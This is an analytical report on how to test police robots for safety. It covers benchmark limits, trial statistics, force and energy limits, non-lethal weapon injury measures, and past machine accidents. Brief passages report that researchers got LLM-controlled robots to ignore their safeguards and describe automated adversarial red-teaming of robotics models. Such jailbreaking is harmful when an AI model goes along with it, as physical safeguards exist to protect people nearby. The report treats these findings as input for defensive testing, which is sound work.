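Google DeepMind released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the model. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Google DeepMind, 2026). These abilities matter in the flat, where the safest response to an unclear shape under a blanket may be to stop and ask the operator. But *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous robots, points out that the benchmark tests an AI model and does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

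Other researchers have begun to test robots' movements instead of their answers. Three benchmarks for vision-language-action models appeared in June 2026. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) checks at every step of a simulated task that the robot stays within limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. It also varies the camera position, the appearance of the scene and the sensor noise. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers 13 types of safety problem in 66 basic scenarios, including misleading instructions and poor visibility. It scores the whole process, so a robot that knocks something over cannot pass just by finishing the task correctly.

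This is the right way to test a distance rule, since a robot that ends its task 2 metres from the man may have brushed past him to get there. But *SafeVLA-Bench*, the third of these benchmarks, used scenes without any people, so a robot could get a perfect score without being tested on the 1-metre rule.

### Why a score is not a proof

Unlike a benchmark, which covers only the examples in it, a proof covers every state in its description. As with the load carrier's recall, a high overall benchmark score can hide a failure that happens whenever a person is lying down.

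The ASIMOV-2.0 tests also end once the model answers, before any robot has moved. If a model correctly orders a stop, the robot still has to receive the order, keep its balance and brake. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) shows that failures can arise at different stages. In long tasks on robot arms, 22% of the subtasks failed. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points, failed movements for another 9, and ending a step too early or too late for the remaining 4. Testers of the 1-metre rule should also record the stage at which each failure occurs, because a robot that fails to detect a person needs a different repair from one with a worn brake.

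People may also try to make the robot break its rules. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) report that researchers have caused robots controlled by language models to ignore their safeguards. An average score is a poor measure of this risk, because an attacker can search for the rare case in which the model fails and then use it repeatedly. Testers therefore need people or software to look for such cases before deployment.

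Google DeepMind has automated part of this search for its robotics models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a method in which one AI model changes an ordinary task to try to make the robot's model fail, the robot's model responds, and a third model judges the response. In one case, the robot's model was asked to point to a flavour of crisps that was not in the picture, and it pointed to a different flavour. Testers could use the same approach to put moving obstacles in the robot dog's path. It can cover far more cases than a human team, but it will miss any kind of failure that the first model never tries to cause or the third does not recognise.

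Google DeepMind does not present these models as safety devices. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a feature that stops work when a person enters the robot's area, but adds that it "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for the newest model, bars safety-critical uses, including any where a malfunction could foreseeably injure or kill someone. The ban almost certainly covers using the model to keep a robot away from a barricaded man. A police force could still test the model for planning and description if a separate monitor enforced the distance.

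### How many clean trials are enough

Testers can't learn from proofs or benchmarks how often the complete robot will break the rule when people are nearby, so they have to run trials. A trial might consist of a volunteer or a dummy coming within 5 metres of the moving robot.

Suppose the robot breaks the rule with probability p in each encounter. The chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n and n is large. After n clean encounters, testers can therefore be 95% confident that p is no higher than about 3/n. This is often called the rule of three.

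After 3,000 encounters without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is about one in 1,000. To support a limit of one in a million, the team would need 3 million such encounters. At 200 encounters a day, 3,000 would take 15 days, but 3 million would take about 41 years of testing every day.

Even at a rate of one violation per 1,000 encounters, a force that sends its robot to 60 incidents a year, with 20 encounters at each, would have 1,200 encounters and could expect about one violation a year. Most violations would not injure anyone, but some would happen in dangerous places, such as beside a staircase.

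The same shortcut shows that a small benchmark can establish little. A model that broke no rules on the 164 images in ASIMOV-2.0 could still have a true violation rate as high as 1.8%, even if the images were a fair sample of real situations.

If the robot breaks the rule once, the testers need more encounters to support the same limit of one in 1,000, about 4,740 in total with no second violation. If they repair the fault instead, they should start counting again from zero, because the earlier encounters were with a different version of the robot. Leaving out only the failed trial because the fault has been fixed would make the result look better than it is.

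The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the team sets up 30 different scenes and repeats each one 100 times. If the robot always behaves the same way in a given scene, the 3,000 trials count as only 30 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from about 0.1% to about 10%. Testers should vary the lighting, floor, clothing, posture and direction of approach, and let people who did not build the robot choose some of the scenes.

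### Using a second system to need fewer trials

A separate monitor can make it easier to show that a robot very rarely breaks a rule. Suppose 3,000 trials without a violation show that the main software breaks the rule in no more than one encounter in 1,000. Another 3,000 trials, in which engineers make the main software fail every time, show that the monitor misses no more than one failure in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both will fail in no more than one encounter in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). This takes 6,000 trials instead of 3 million, though the team's confidence in the combined limit is nearer 90% than the 95% it has in each separate limit, since either could be wrong.

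The combined failure rate depends on whether the monitor and the main software fail independently. Thick smoke could blind the camera and the laser scanner at once. If both systems failed in smoke, and one encounter in 1,000 happened in smoke, the true rate would be about one in 1,000 and the monitor would add almost no protection. Testers should therefore try the monitor in the conditions that make the main software fail. They would learn more about the combined risk from a few dozen trials in smoke than from thousands in a well-lit corridor.

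### What simulation can add

In simulation, a team can run 3 million encounters in days, with people of every size approaching from every direction. If the robot breaks the rule in 40 of them, engineers can study each case and repeat it with the real robot.

However, 3 million simulated encounters without a rule violation support a limit of one in a million only inside the simulation. Perlo and colleagues describe the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting AI models that learned in simulations to behave as intended in the physical world. For example, a simulated kitchen floor may have the same grip everywhere, while a real one has a patch of cooking oil, and running the simulation another million times will not reveal the problem if the oil is left out.

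Testers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality. Suppose the simulation predicts that the robot will stop in 0.9 metres on dry tiles and 1.2 metres on wet ones. If 20 real stops average 0.9 metres on dry tiles but 1.8 metres on wet ones, the team can use the simulation for dry floors but should correct it before using it for wet ones. Human behaviour is harder to check this way because testers cannot repeatedly stage a realistic siege with a frightened man.

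Trials and simulations will miss some failures, so the Department of Defense recommends monitoring military systems in use, testing them regularly in realistic scenarios and having special teams try to make them fail. A police force could similarly log how close its robot came to a person on each deployment. If the average falls from 1.3 metres to 1.1 over six months, the force can inspect the brakes and sensors before anyone is hurt.

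### After an update or a move

Trials of one software version are weaker evidence about the next, and how much weaker depends on what changed. The braking tests still count if an update affects only the colour of the operator's screen. But if developers retrain the model that detects people, the detection trials should start again, because the new version may miss people whom the old one found. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be retested for the same reason.

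Police may not always know that a robot's software has changed. Hansen and Xu describe a model that developers use through an online service, which the supplier could revise without touching the robot. A contract should require the supplier to keep the tested version available and to announce any replacement in advance. The robot should also record its software version on every deployment, so that investigators do not rely on tests of software it was no longer running.

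Test evidence can stop applying when the setting changes, even if the robot does not. A team that ran 3,000 encounters in an office corridor without the robot breaking a rule has learned little about how it will behave in a smoky flat or on an icy street. The proof of the decision rules remains valid, but its assumptions may be false in the new setting. On ice, for example, the robot's deceleration might fall from 3 metres per second squared to 0.5, so once it began braking it would need about 2.6 metres to stop instead of 0.4.

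Engineers can have the robot check some of these assumptions itself. It could make a short test stop at the start of each deployment, measure how far it slides and lower its top speed to match. On that ice, it would have to slow to about 0.8 metres a second to keep its original stopping distance of 0.9 metres. It cannot test as easily whether it detects everyone in the room, because it cannot count the people it has missed. Before the robot moves, an officer could compare the people marked on the operator's screen with those the police know are there, and keep the robot still if anyone is missing from the screen.

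## How much force can a robot's body safely apply to a person?

Even a robot that follows a good rule for keeping its distance will sometimes touch people, because they trip, reach out or walk into it. Testers therefore also need a limit on how hard the robot may press or hit. Engineers and regulators have worked out such limits for factory staff and for people underneath drones, but these limits largely don't cover police robots.

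The limits use three quantities. Force, in newtons, is how hard the robot pushes. A one-kilogram bag of sugar resting on a hand pushes down with about 10 newtons. Pressure is force divided by the area of contact, so the same force produces much higher pressure under a sharp corner than under a flat pad. Kinetic energy, in joules, is the energy of the robot's motion and equals half its mass times the square of its speed.

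### Limits for robots beside factory workers

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists limits on force, pressure and energy for the human body, as Feng and colleagues note. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations.

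The standard gives limits for two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot knocks into someone who can move away, as when it bumps a worker's shoulder. In quasi-static contact, it traps part of the body, such as a hand against a table, and the force lasts until the robot backs off or someone frees the hand. A gripper closing on the barricaded man's fingers would be quasi-static contact even if the rest of the robot stood still.

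Testers can measure a collision by driving the robot into a rig instead of a person. A simple rig has a force sensor behind a spring, with a soft pad on the front. Testers choose a spring and pad that give way about as much as the part of the body they are studying, since a thigh yields more than a forehead. A pressure-sensitive film on the pad shows where the pressure was highest. In the sensor's recording, an early spike is the blow, and any force that remains half a second later means the robot is still pushing. Testers run the collision at the highest speed and heaviest load the robot will have in service, then compare both forces with the limits.

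ISO wrote the standard for workplaces that are closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. The standard excludes law enforcement, military use and service robots that the public can reach, as well as the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. A robot dog with an arm, used in a third-floor flat, is therefore outside the standard for several reasons.

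Even in factories, the contact limits are only guidance, because ISO put them in an annex marked "informative". If a manufacturer tells a city council that its robot meets the ISO force limits, residents cannot easily look them up, because ISO sells the document for 227 Swiss francs and bars buyers from posting it online without written permission.

A police force could still use the test method and treat the factory limits as a ceiling. A robot that presses too hard for a working adult's hand certainly presses too hard for a child's, but passing the test doesn't show that it is safe for a child or for an 85-year-old with brittle bones.

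### Service robots and robots that balance

For mobile robots outside industry, ISO refers readers to another of its standards, ISO 13482. It more closely fits robots working in a flat or on a pavement, but buyers should check that its scope includes police work before accepting a certificate.

ISO is also drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, on legs or wheels. Such robots were already in use when ISO members received the proposal for the standard. According to the proposal, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial sites. The standard was a working draft in June 2025 and a committee draft by June 2026, so it could still change. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it.

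The new ISO standard will probably not apply to police robot dogs. The draft covers only workplaces closed to the public, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The second exclusion makes little sense for falls, because a robot dog that loses its balance falls just as hard when an operator is steering it.

### Limits for drones over people

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes injury limits for drones flown over people, and they protect passers-by as well as workers. Under *Operations Over Human Beings* (2021), in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), a Category 2 drone must not cause an injury as severe as one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. That is about 15 joules, the energy of a 1.5-kilogram weight dropped from one metre.

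For Category 3, the limit is 25 foot-pounds, about 34 joules. Because this limit is higher, these drones may not fly over open-air crowds. They also may not linger over people, with a few exceptions, such as on a closed site where everyone knows a drone may pass overhead. Drones in either category must not have exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

The FAA took the numbers from research on falling debris at military test ranges and from its own rules for commercial space launches, according to *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021). The test-range standards assume that a rigid fragment transfers all its energy to the person it hits. The FAA says that it set its lower limit by considering different groups of people and averaging the risk across them.

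The FAA kept its limits despite objections that they were too strict or too lenient. Drone companies and researchers said they were too strict because a drone, unlike a metal fragment, flexes or breaks on impact. Several individuals complained that the assumptions came from studies from the 1960s. Others worried that the limits would not protect children, elderly people or people with disabilities. New York City asked what a level 3 injury, which doctors class as serious, would mean for an infant or an elderly person in a crowd.

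ASSURE, a research group funded by the FAA, ran more than 500 impact tests and simulations with 16 drones and other objects, including wooden blocks to represent rigid objects. The researchers first measured impacts on crash-test dummies and then compared the results with tests on human cadavers. In one orientation, a DJI Phantom 3 drone had to strike with 130 foot-pounds of energy to cause a head injury as severe as a rigid object would cause at 11 foot-pounds.

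The researchers judged that injury with the head injury criterion, which raises the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, to the power of 2.5 and multiplies the result by the duration in seconds. An acceleration of 100 times gravity for 10 milliseconds scores 1,000. Half that acceleration for twice as long changes the head's speed by the same amount but scores only about 265, with 15 of the 20 milliseconds counted, the most this version of the criterion allows. A drone that bends on impact spreads the blow over a longer time and so does less harm.

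ASSURE also found that small changes in the drone's angle or the point of impact greatly changed how much energy reached the person. Impacts from police robots probably vary in a similar way, so testers should not rely on one head-on collision with a flat panel.

A drone maker can show compliance by test, analysis or inspection, using a method that the FAA has accepted. The maker must let the agency inspect its data and witness tests on request. The FAA accepted another method, from the company AVSS, in October 2025, according to its *Accepted Means of Compliance for Small Unmanned (sUA) Aircraft* (2025). This arrangement combines an injury limit with an approved way to test for it, so a regulator could copy it to apply the Policing Project's proposed safety thresholds.

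### How much energy police robots carry

The patrol robot in Dublin, Ohio, weighs roughly 180 kilograms. At 1.34 metres a second, an ordinary walking pace, it has about 162 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 180 × 1.34²). The table compares it with two of the NYPD's robots. All the speeds are assumed except the PackBot's, which is the top speed the department gives.

| Robot | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy | Speed at which it would carry 34 J |
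|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot | 180 kg | 1.34 m/s | 162 J | 0.61 m/s |
| Robot dog, walking | 32 kg | 1.6 m/s | 41 J | 1.46 m/s |
| Robot dog, running | 32 kg | 3 m/s | 144 J | 1.46 m/s |
| PackBot at top speed | 26 kg | 2.5 m/s | 81 J | 1.61 m/s |

All four figures exceed 34 joules, the higher of the two drone limits. Halving the patrol robot's speed would cut its energy by three quarters, to about 40 joules, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed.

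The FAA limit is based on the energy a rigid object transfers to a person, but the table gives the energy a robot carries before it hits anyone. The table therefore does not show that the patrol robot is nearly five times as dangerous as a drone is allowed to be. The Phantom 3 carried 130 foot-pounds (about 176 joules), more than the patrol robot does, yet the resulting head injury only just reached the stricter limit.

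### Why energy alone misleads

How much of the energy harms a person depends partly on what is behind them. Suppose the patrol robot runs into an 80-kilogram man in the open, and the two move on together. They would move at 0.93 metres a second (180 × 1.34 ÷ 260) and have about 112 joules of kinetic energy. The other 50 joules would deform the man and the robot. If he had his back to a wall, all 162 joules would go into deforming him, the robot and the wall, and the motors might add more.

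The force then depends on how far the surfaces give way. If padding and flesh stop the robot over 10 centimetres, the average force is about 1,600 newtons (162 joules ÷ 0.1 metres). Over 2 centimetres, it is about 8,100 newtons. Soft padding can therefore make a robot much safer without changing its energy.

Sharp edges concentrate force. A push of 100 newtons through a 20-square-centimetre pad creates a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through the half-square-centimetre corner of a metal bracket creates 200 newtons per square centimetre. Police often bolt cameras, lights and radios onto robots after buying them, so testers should check the robot with all its accessories attached.

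Kinetic energy is almost useless for judging whether a robot can crush someone. A 200-gram gripper finger closing at 5 centimetres a second has only 0.00025 joules of it, but the finger's motor could keep squeezing a person's hand with 200 newtons for as long as it had power. Testers should put a force sensor inside the gripper, and in any gap between the robot's legs and body where a hand could fit.

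A gentle collision can also cause a serious fall. If a robot dog knocks over a 60-kilogram woman and her centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, more than ten times the robot's kinetic energy at walking speed. The robot could pass a contact test and still cause her to break a hip. Testers therefore need to measure how hard a push makes people lose their balance, using volunteers in safety harnesses and assuming that frail people will fall more easily.

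A robot arm 80 centimetres above the floor would hit most adults around the hip but might hit a three-year-old in the face. Testers should therefore measure the impact at the height of a child's head and apply a force limit suited to the head. They should do this even if children are unlikely to be present, because police may not know who is in a flat.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

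Engineers can usually make a factory arm safer by cutting power to its motors, because brakes hold the joints in place, but a legged robot needs powered motors to stay standing. The ISO draft describes such robots as ones that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

If a 32-kilogram robot dog's body drops 0.4 metres when the motors lose power, it gains about 126 joules (32 × 9.81 × 0.4), three times its energy at a walk. The folding legs would absorb some of this. A fall down a staircase 2.5 metres high would release about 785 joules in total, some of it at each step the robot hit. An officer who pressed the emergency stop to protect a colleague on the stairs could make the robot fall on that colleague.

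Crouching before the motors switch off, as suggested earlier, avoids this drop, but it might take 1.5 seconds, and the robot could crush a foot on the way down. Testers should place a dummy's leg under the body and measure the force of a controlled crouch and of a sudden collapse. They should repeat this with the robot's arm stretched out and with the robot halfway up a staircase. They should also test it with the battery disconnected, because a flat battery or broken cable would leave no power for the crouch.

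The right response is less clear when the robot has trapped someone's fingers. The arm should stop pulling immediately, but the legs should keep their power so the robot doesn't fall with the person's hand in its gripper. Separate stops for the arm and legs would allow this, but only if the gripper goes slack rather than locking shut when it loses power. ISO's factory standard covers how to move a robot without drive power. Police robots need an equivalent, such as a lever that lets an officer open an unpowered gripper by hand.

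### Force applied on purpose

The limits discussed so far are meant to make accidental contact harmless. Whether police should let a robot push or pin someone on purpose is a separate question, but a police department that allowed it could not simply use these limits, because a robot that kept to them might be too weak to hold anyone. Armed forces and police have faced a similar problem with weapons such as Tasers and foam-tipped projectiles, which are supposed to stop a person without killing or permanently injuring them.

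The Department of Defense uses a measure called risk of significant injury. Its *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (Instruction 3200.19, 2012) defines an injury as significant if it is fatal, is permanent, or needs at least emergency care from a first responder, such as resuscitation. Other injuries that people can treat themselves, or with help from a fellow soldier, do not count. A bruised arm would not be significant, but a broken arm that needed an ambulance probably would be.

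Rush (2018) explains in *Risk of Significant Injury Parameters for Non-Lethal Weapons Solutions* that developers usually state the risk as a percentage for a group of people. This can hide large differences within the group. Suppose that pinning would significantly injure 1% of healthy adults and 20% of frail people, and that one in ten people a robot pins is frail. The overall risk would be 2.9%, which greatly understates the risk to frail people and overstates it for everyone else. Rush advises developers to specify the group and to overestimate the risk when they are unsure.

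Researchers cannot injure volunteers to find the percentage, so they use substitutes for the human body. Kapeles and Bir (2020), in *Human Effects Assessment of 40mm Nonlethal Impact Munitions*, tested two kinds of soft-nosed projectile. They calculated the Blunt Criterion, a score that relates a projectile's energy to its width and the size of the body it hits, and used two previously validated body substitutes to estimate the risk of injury. Kapeles worked for the manufacturer, so a buyer would want someone else to repeat the tests. Robot testers would need different substitutes, because a small, fast projectile injures people differently from a heavy robot leaning on someone's chest.

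A board of military medical and safety representatives reviews the evidence before the Pentagon makes major decisions about a weapon. Programme staff present their case to the board but cannot join its deliberations. However, the Pentagon lets the developers who write the weapon's requirements decide how much risk is acceptable, in consultation with troops. It grades the evidence on a nine-level scale, from theoretical analysis to operational tests with people or surrogates, but does not require a weapon to reach any particular level.

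The Pentagon introduced these rules after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, found serious gaps. GAO's *Defense Management* (2009) reported that the Pentagon had no clear method for estimating how non-lethal weapons affect people. Officials could also skip their own tests of commercial products and use the contractor's data. Police buy most of their robots as commercial products, so they could easily end up relying on contractors' data too.

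Police could use the Pentagon's measure to report test results, because "3% of healthy adults would need emergency care" is clearer than "low risk". They should not copy how the Pentagon sets the acceptable percentage, because the unit that wants the robot would have too much influence over it. The Pentagon's instruction leaves operator injuries to other procedures, but a police version would have to include them, because an arm strong enough to pin a man could also injure the officer handcuffing him.

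The UK has an independent medical committee, MILLWEC, that advises on such weapons. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, sponsors it. MILLWEC replaced SACMILL, which the Ministry of Defence had sponsored. SACMILL had an independent chair and mostly medical and academic members, with three from government. SACMILL and its predecessor had published medical statements since 2002, according to SACMILL's *Medical statements providing advice on the medical implications* (2015).

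The current committee, MILLWEC, describes its work in *Medical Implications of Less Lethal Weapons Expert Committee*. It issues statements on the medical effects that particular weapons have when officers follow official guidance. It also advises on how likely an injury is if a weapon hits a certain part of the body, which a single percentage leaves out. It does not advise suppliers. It also does not carry out or commission research, so it depends on tests by others.

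The committee's predecessor, SACMILL, also reviewed new versions of existing weapons. Its *Statement on the Medical Implications of the TASER 7™ Conducted Energy Device* (2020) responded to a Home Office request about a weapon that resembled the earlier TASER X2 but had a different probe design and other changes. A robot dog with a new gripper should likewise get a new medical opinion.

The British committee is the better model for police robots because its advice is independent of both the manufacturer and the police unit that wants the machine. Its remit would have to expand to cover unarmed robots, which are not less-lethal weapons. It would also have to consider injuries outside correct use, such as when a robot falls, malfunctions or meets someone who fights back. It would need data from independent collision tests, which someone else would have to pay for. It could then estimate how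 likely the robot's arm is to break an adult's wrist at each permitted speed, and give a separate estimate for a blow to a child's face.

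## What should testers learn from earlier accidents and prototype failures?

Earlier accidents are an easy source of ideas for tests because they show how machines can hurt people in ways designers did not expect. Most of the well-documented cases involve weapons or boats, and few involve police robots. But a broken pin, a stray command or a crew that trusts its software too much could also cause an accident with a robot dog.

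### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft, 2003

A Patriot battery finds incoming missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile built to home in on radar, according to a British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004). The other was a US Navy Hornet, which the system classified as a ballistic missile.

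The US and British governments explained the loss of the Tornado differently. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Britain also blamed the identification system, but added that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the US Army acknowledged a training problem. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

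The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, often had too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The identification system performed very poorly, batteries had weak links to other units, and the Patriot worked largely automatically, with operators trained to trust its software. That level of automation makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while allied aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

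Even accurate software would raise many false alarms under those conditions. Suppose, hypothetically, that it mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. It would report about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost half of its alarms would be wrong.

Testers could have exposed this in an operational test by surrounding a battery with friendly aircraft, switching off some of their transponders, cutting the crew's link to headquarters and counting how often the crew fired. But exercises had already revealed the identification problem many times, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Another test would have helped only if a bad result could block deployment, as the lack of a safety release can for Army equipment.

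### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at South Africa's Lohatla training centre swung round and fired along a line of other gun crews, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

Defence minister Lekota (2007) described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight twin-barrelled guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. The crews had set them to manual mode, in which they aim the gun and then clamp the barrel in place. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second.

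Other reports describe the burst differently. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives its length as an eighth of a second, while *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. A recorder on the gun could have settled how long the burst lasted.

*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive had broken. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it or explained how to prevent it.

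The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns. If those pins had broken before the accident, inspectors opening ten guns at random would have had about a 93% chance of finding at least one sheared pin. Test firing had not revealed a problem, as another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble two days before the accident.

The board and the police ruled out software and negligence, but Richard Young, head of the technology firm CCII, disagreed. He told Engelbrecht that the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, were apparently missing. He also told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in earlier South African trials, and that it had knocked down the steel poles meant to restrain it. This is one outsider's account, but if it is true, the army had a warning from its own tests.

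The public could not compare his claims with the full findings. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, a later defence minister confirmed that the report was complete but said the head of the armed forces would brief her on it in person because the incident was sensitive.

Working end-stops would probably have protected the other crews whether the cause was a broken pin or a software fault. After each repair, technicians could have unloaded the gun and driven it against its stops before letting the crew fire again.

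### SWORDS, the armed robot in Iraq

SWORDS was a small, remote-controlled tracked robot with a machine gun. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. Troops immediately put them behind sandbags and had orders to keep them in fixed positions, partly because of "involuntary movements", according to *Gun-toting robots*, an article in the trade magazine National Defense. A rumour later spread online that the Army had withdrawn the robots after their guns moved without a command.

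The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, denied this. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reports that a company spokesperson acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot received its safety certification. A loose wire caused one, and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. An Army official who had earlier described unintended gun movements confirmed that the robots were still in Iraq.

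If the company's account is accurate, testing succeeded in finding the faults before soldiers used the robots in a war. But the account may be incomplete. Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* quotes *Popular Mechanics*, which found that the companies had never directly explained the "technical issues" mentioned in an earlier statement.

The company fixed the electrical faults with double soldering and redundant circuits. Testers could check these fixes by shaking the robot and disconnecting each wire in turn, with the gun unloaded. Gizmodo was too pessimistic in concluding that nobody could do much about the burnt-out motor. Engineers could fit a brake that locks when the motor fails, then cut the motor's power on a steep slope to see whether the robot stays put.

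### The patrol robot and the toddler, 2016

On 7 July 2016, a Knightscope K5 robot and a 16-month-old boy collided while the robot was patrolling a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The boy had a scraped leg and a swollen foot. His mother said that the robot hit his head, knocked him face down, kept moving and ran over his right foot, according to *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016). Dublin, Ohio, later used the same model.

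Knightscope (2016) gave a different account in its first incident report, writing that the robot veered left to avoid the boy, who then ran backwards into its front quarter, and that the robot stopped and the boy fell. But in KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, a company representative said the robot had already stopped when the boy ran into it. The difference matters because in the written report the robot was still moving with a toddler beside it.

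The robot recorded no vibration alert, and its motors did not show the fault that hitting an obstacle would cause. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) presents this as an admission that the sensors had failed to register an obstacle correctly. It could also mean that the robot never rolled over the boy's foot. An independent investigator with the robot's video and motor records could probably have determined which explanation was right. The shopping centre suspended the robots pending an investigation.

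A test with a stationary dummy in front of the robot would miss this kind of collision. Testers need a child-sized dummy that runs towards the robot, turns and backs into its side. They should also put a dummy foot under the wheels to measure the force and check whether the robot detects the foot.

An energy limit would not have protected the boy's foot. According to Crowe, the robot weighed 300 pounds (136 kilograms). At the company's typical speed of about one mile an hour, a robot of that weight has about 14 joules of kinetic energy, just under the stricter drone limit. But driving slowly does little to reduce the load on a foot under a wheel.

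### The Navy's drone boats, 2025

The US Navy had two accidents within weeks while testing autonomous boats off California. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel made by BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. The Navy stopped the test early and asked the Coast Guard and harbour patrol for help, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

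In July, another drone boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second boat hit it at high speed and rode over its deck. Video described in The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) appears to show the moving boat strike a wave just before impact.

The causes of the accidents are less certain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* records that the towed vessel reportedly received an inadvertent command. One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and separate autonomous software, according to a Reuters report in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which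 supplied some of the software. L3Harris stood by its product's safety, and the pause does not prove that its software was at fault.

Before towing a drone boat, the crew could disconnect its engine controls, and testers could check this at the dock by sending commands to accelerate. To help prevent another collision like the one in July, testers could place a cheap, stationary floating target with no position signal in the water and see whether an approaching drone boat avoids it.

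The capsizing and the deaths at Lohatla both happened outside routine operation. The vessel was under tow, and the gun had just come back from repair. Similar situations arise with police robots, for example when an officer carries one downstairs, changes its battery or frees a trapped leg. Test plans should include these situations because people are touching the robot and may assume it cannot move.

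### Turning an old fault into a new test

The US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E directs programmes to use data from earlier mishaps. The method also works for a police force with one robot, for example after a prototype robot dog swings its arm without a command while a technician is kneeling beside it.

The team should record the fault before anyone restarts the robot and loses evidence. The record should include the commands the robot received, its software version, battery level, the position of every joint, where people were, and how many hours it had run. The team should also record faulty movements that hurt nobody, since people may have escaped injury only by luck.

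Next, the team looks for the cause. Perhaps a loose connector briefly cut power to the arm's controller, which restarted and carried out an old command. The team can check this by loosening the connector again. If the arm does not move, they have not confirmed the cause, and replacing the connector may not fix the problem.

They then look for the same cause in the new design, and they should define it broadly. A new robot may have a better connector but still carry out old commands after a restart, which a flat battery could also trigger. Faults in very different machines can suggest where to look:

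| Earlier fault | Where a police robot might have it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crews trusted software that mistook friendly aircraft for missiles | Software that marks possible weapons on the operator's screen | Use rooms with no weapons and count how often officers act on a false alarm |
| A connection in the Lohatla gun's turning mechanism broke | Gears, clutches and brakes in the arm | Disconnect the part and check that a mechanical stop still limits the arm |
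| A wire came loose in a SWORDS robot | Cables that bend with each step | Cut each signal while the robot is walking |
| A toddler backed into a K5 | Blind spots beside the legs or wheels | Move a child-sized dummy into the robot from every side |
| A drone boat accelerated under tow | A robot that officers are carrying or repairing | Send movement commands and check that the motors stay off |

After that, the team repeats the conditions that triggered the fault, first with the old part and then with the new one. Finally, it lists every change, including those made at the same time for other reasons. If engineers replaced the connector and also lowered the arm's speed, a later update that restores the speed could bring back part of the danger.

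### How many clean hours show that a repair worked?

Suppose a prototype makes two uncommanded movements in 400 hours of testing, an average of one every 200 hours. Engineers replace a connector, and the robot then runs for 600 hours without another. This result seems convincing because the failure-free run is 50% longer than the original test.

At the old rate of one movement every 200 hours, the team would expect three movements in 600 hours if the repair did nothing. If movements happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none would then be e⁻³, or about 5%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the new rate is 3/600, which equals the old rate, so the team cannot yet claim with more than 95% confidence that the robot is safer.

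Even this overstates the evidence, because it treats the old rate as known. With only two movements to go on, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 55 hours to one every 1,650 hours. A fairer calculation is the probability that both movements would fall in the first 400 of the 1,000 hours by chance, which is 16% (0.4 × 0.4). To bring that down to 5%, the robot would need about 1,390 clean hours after the repair.

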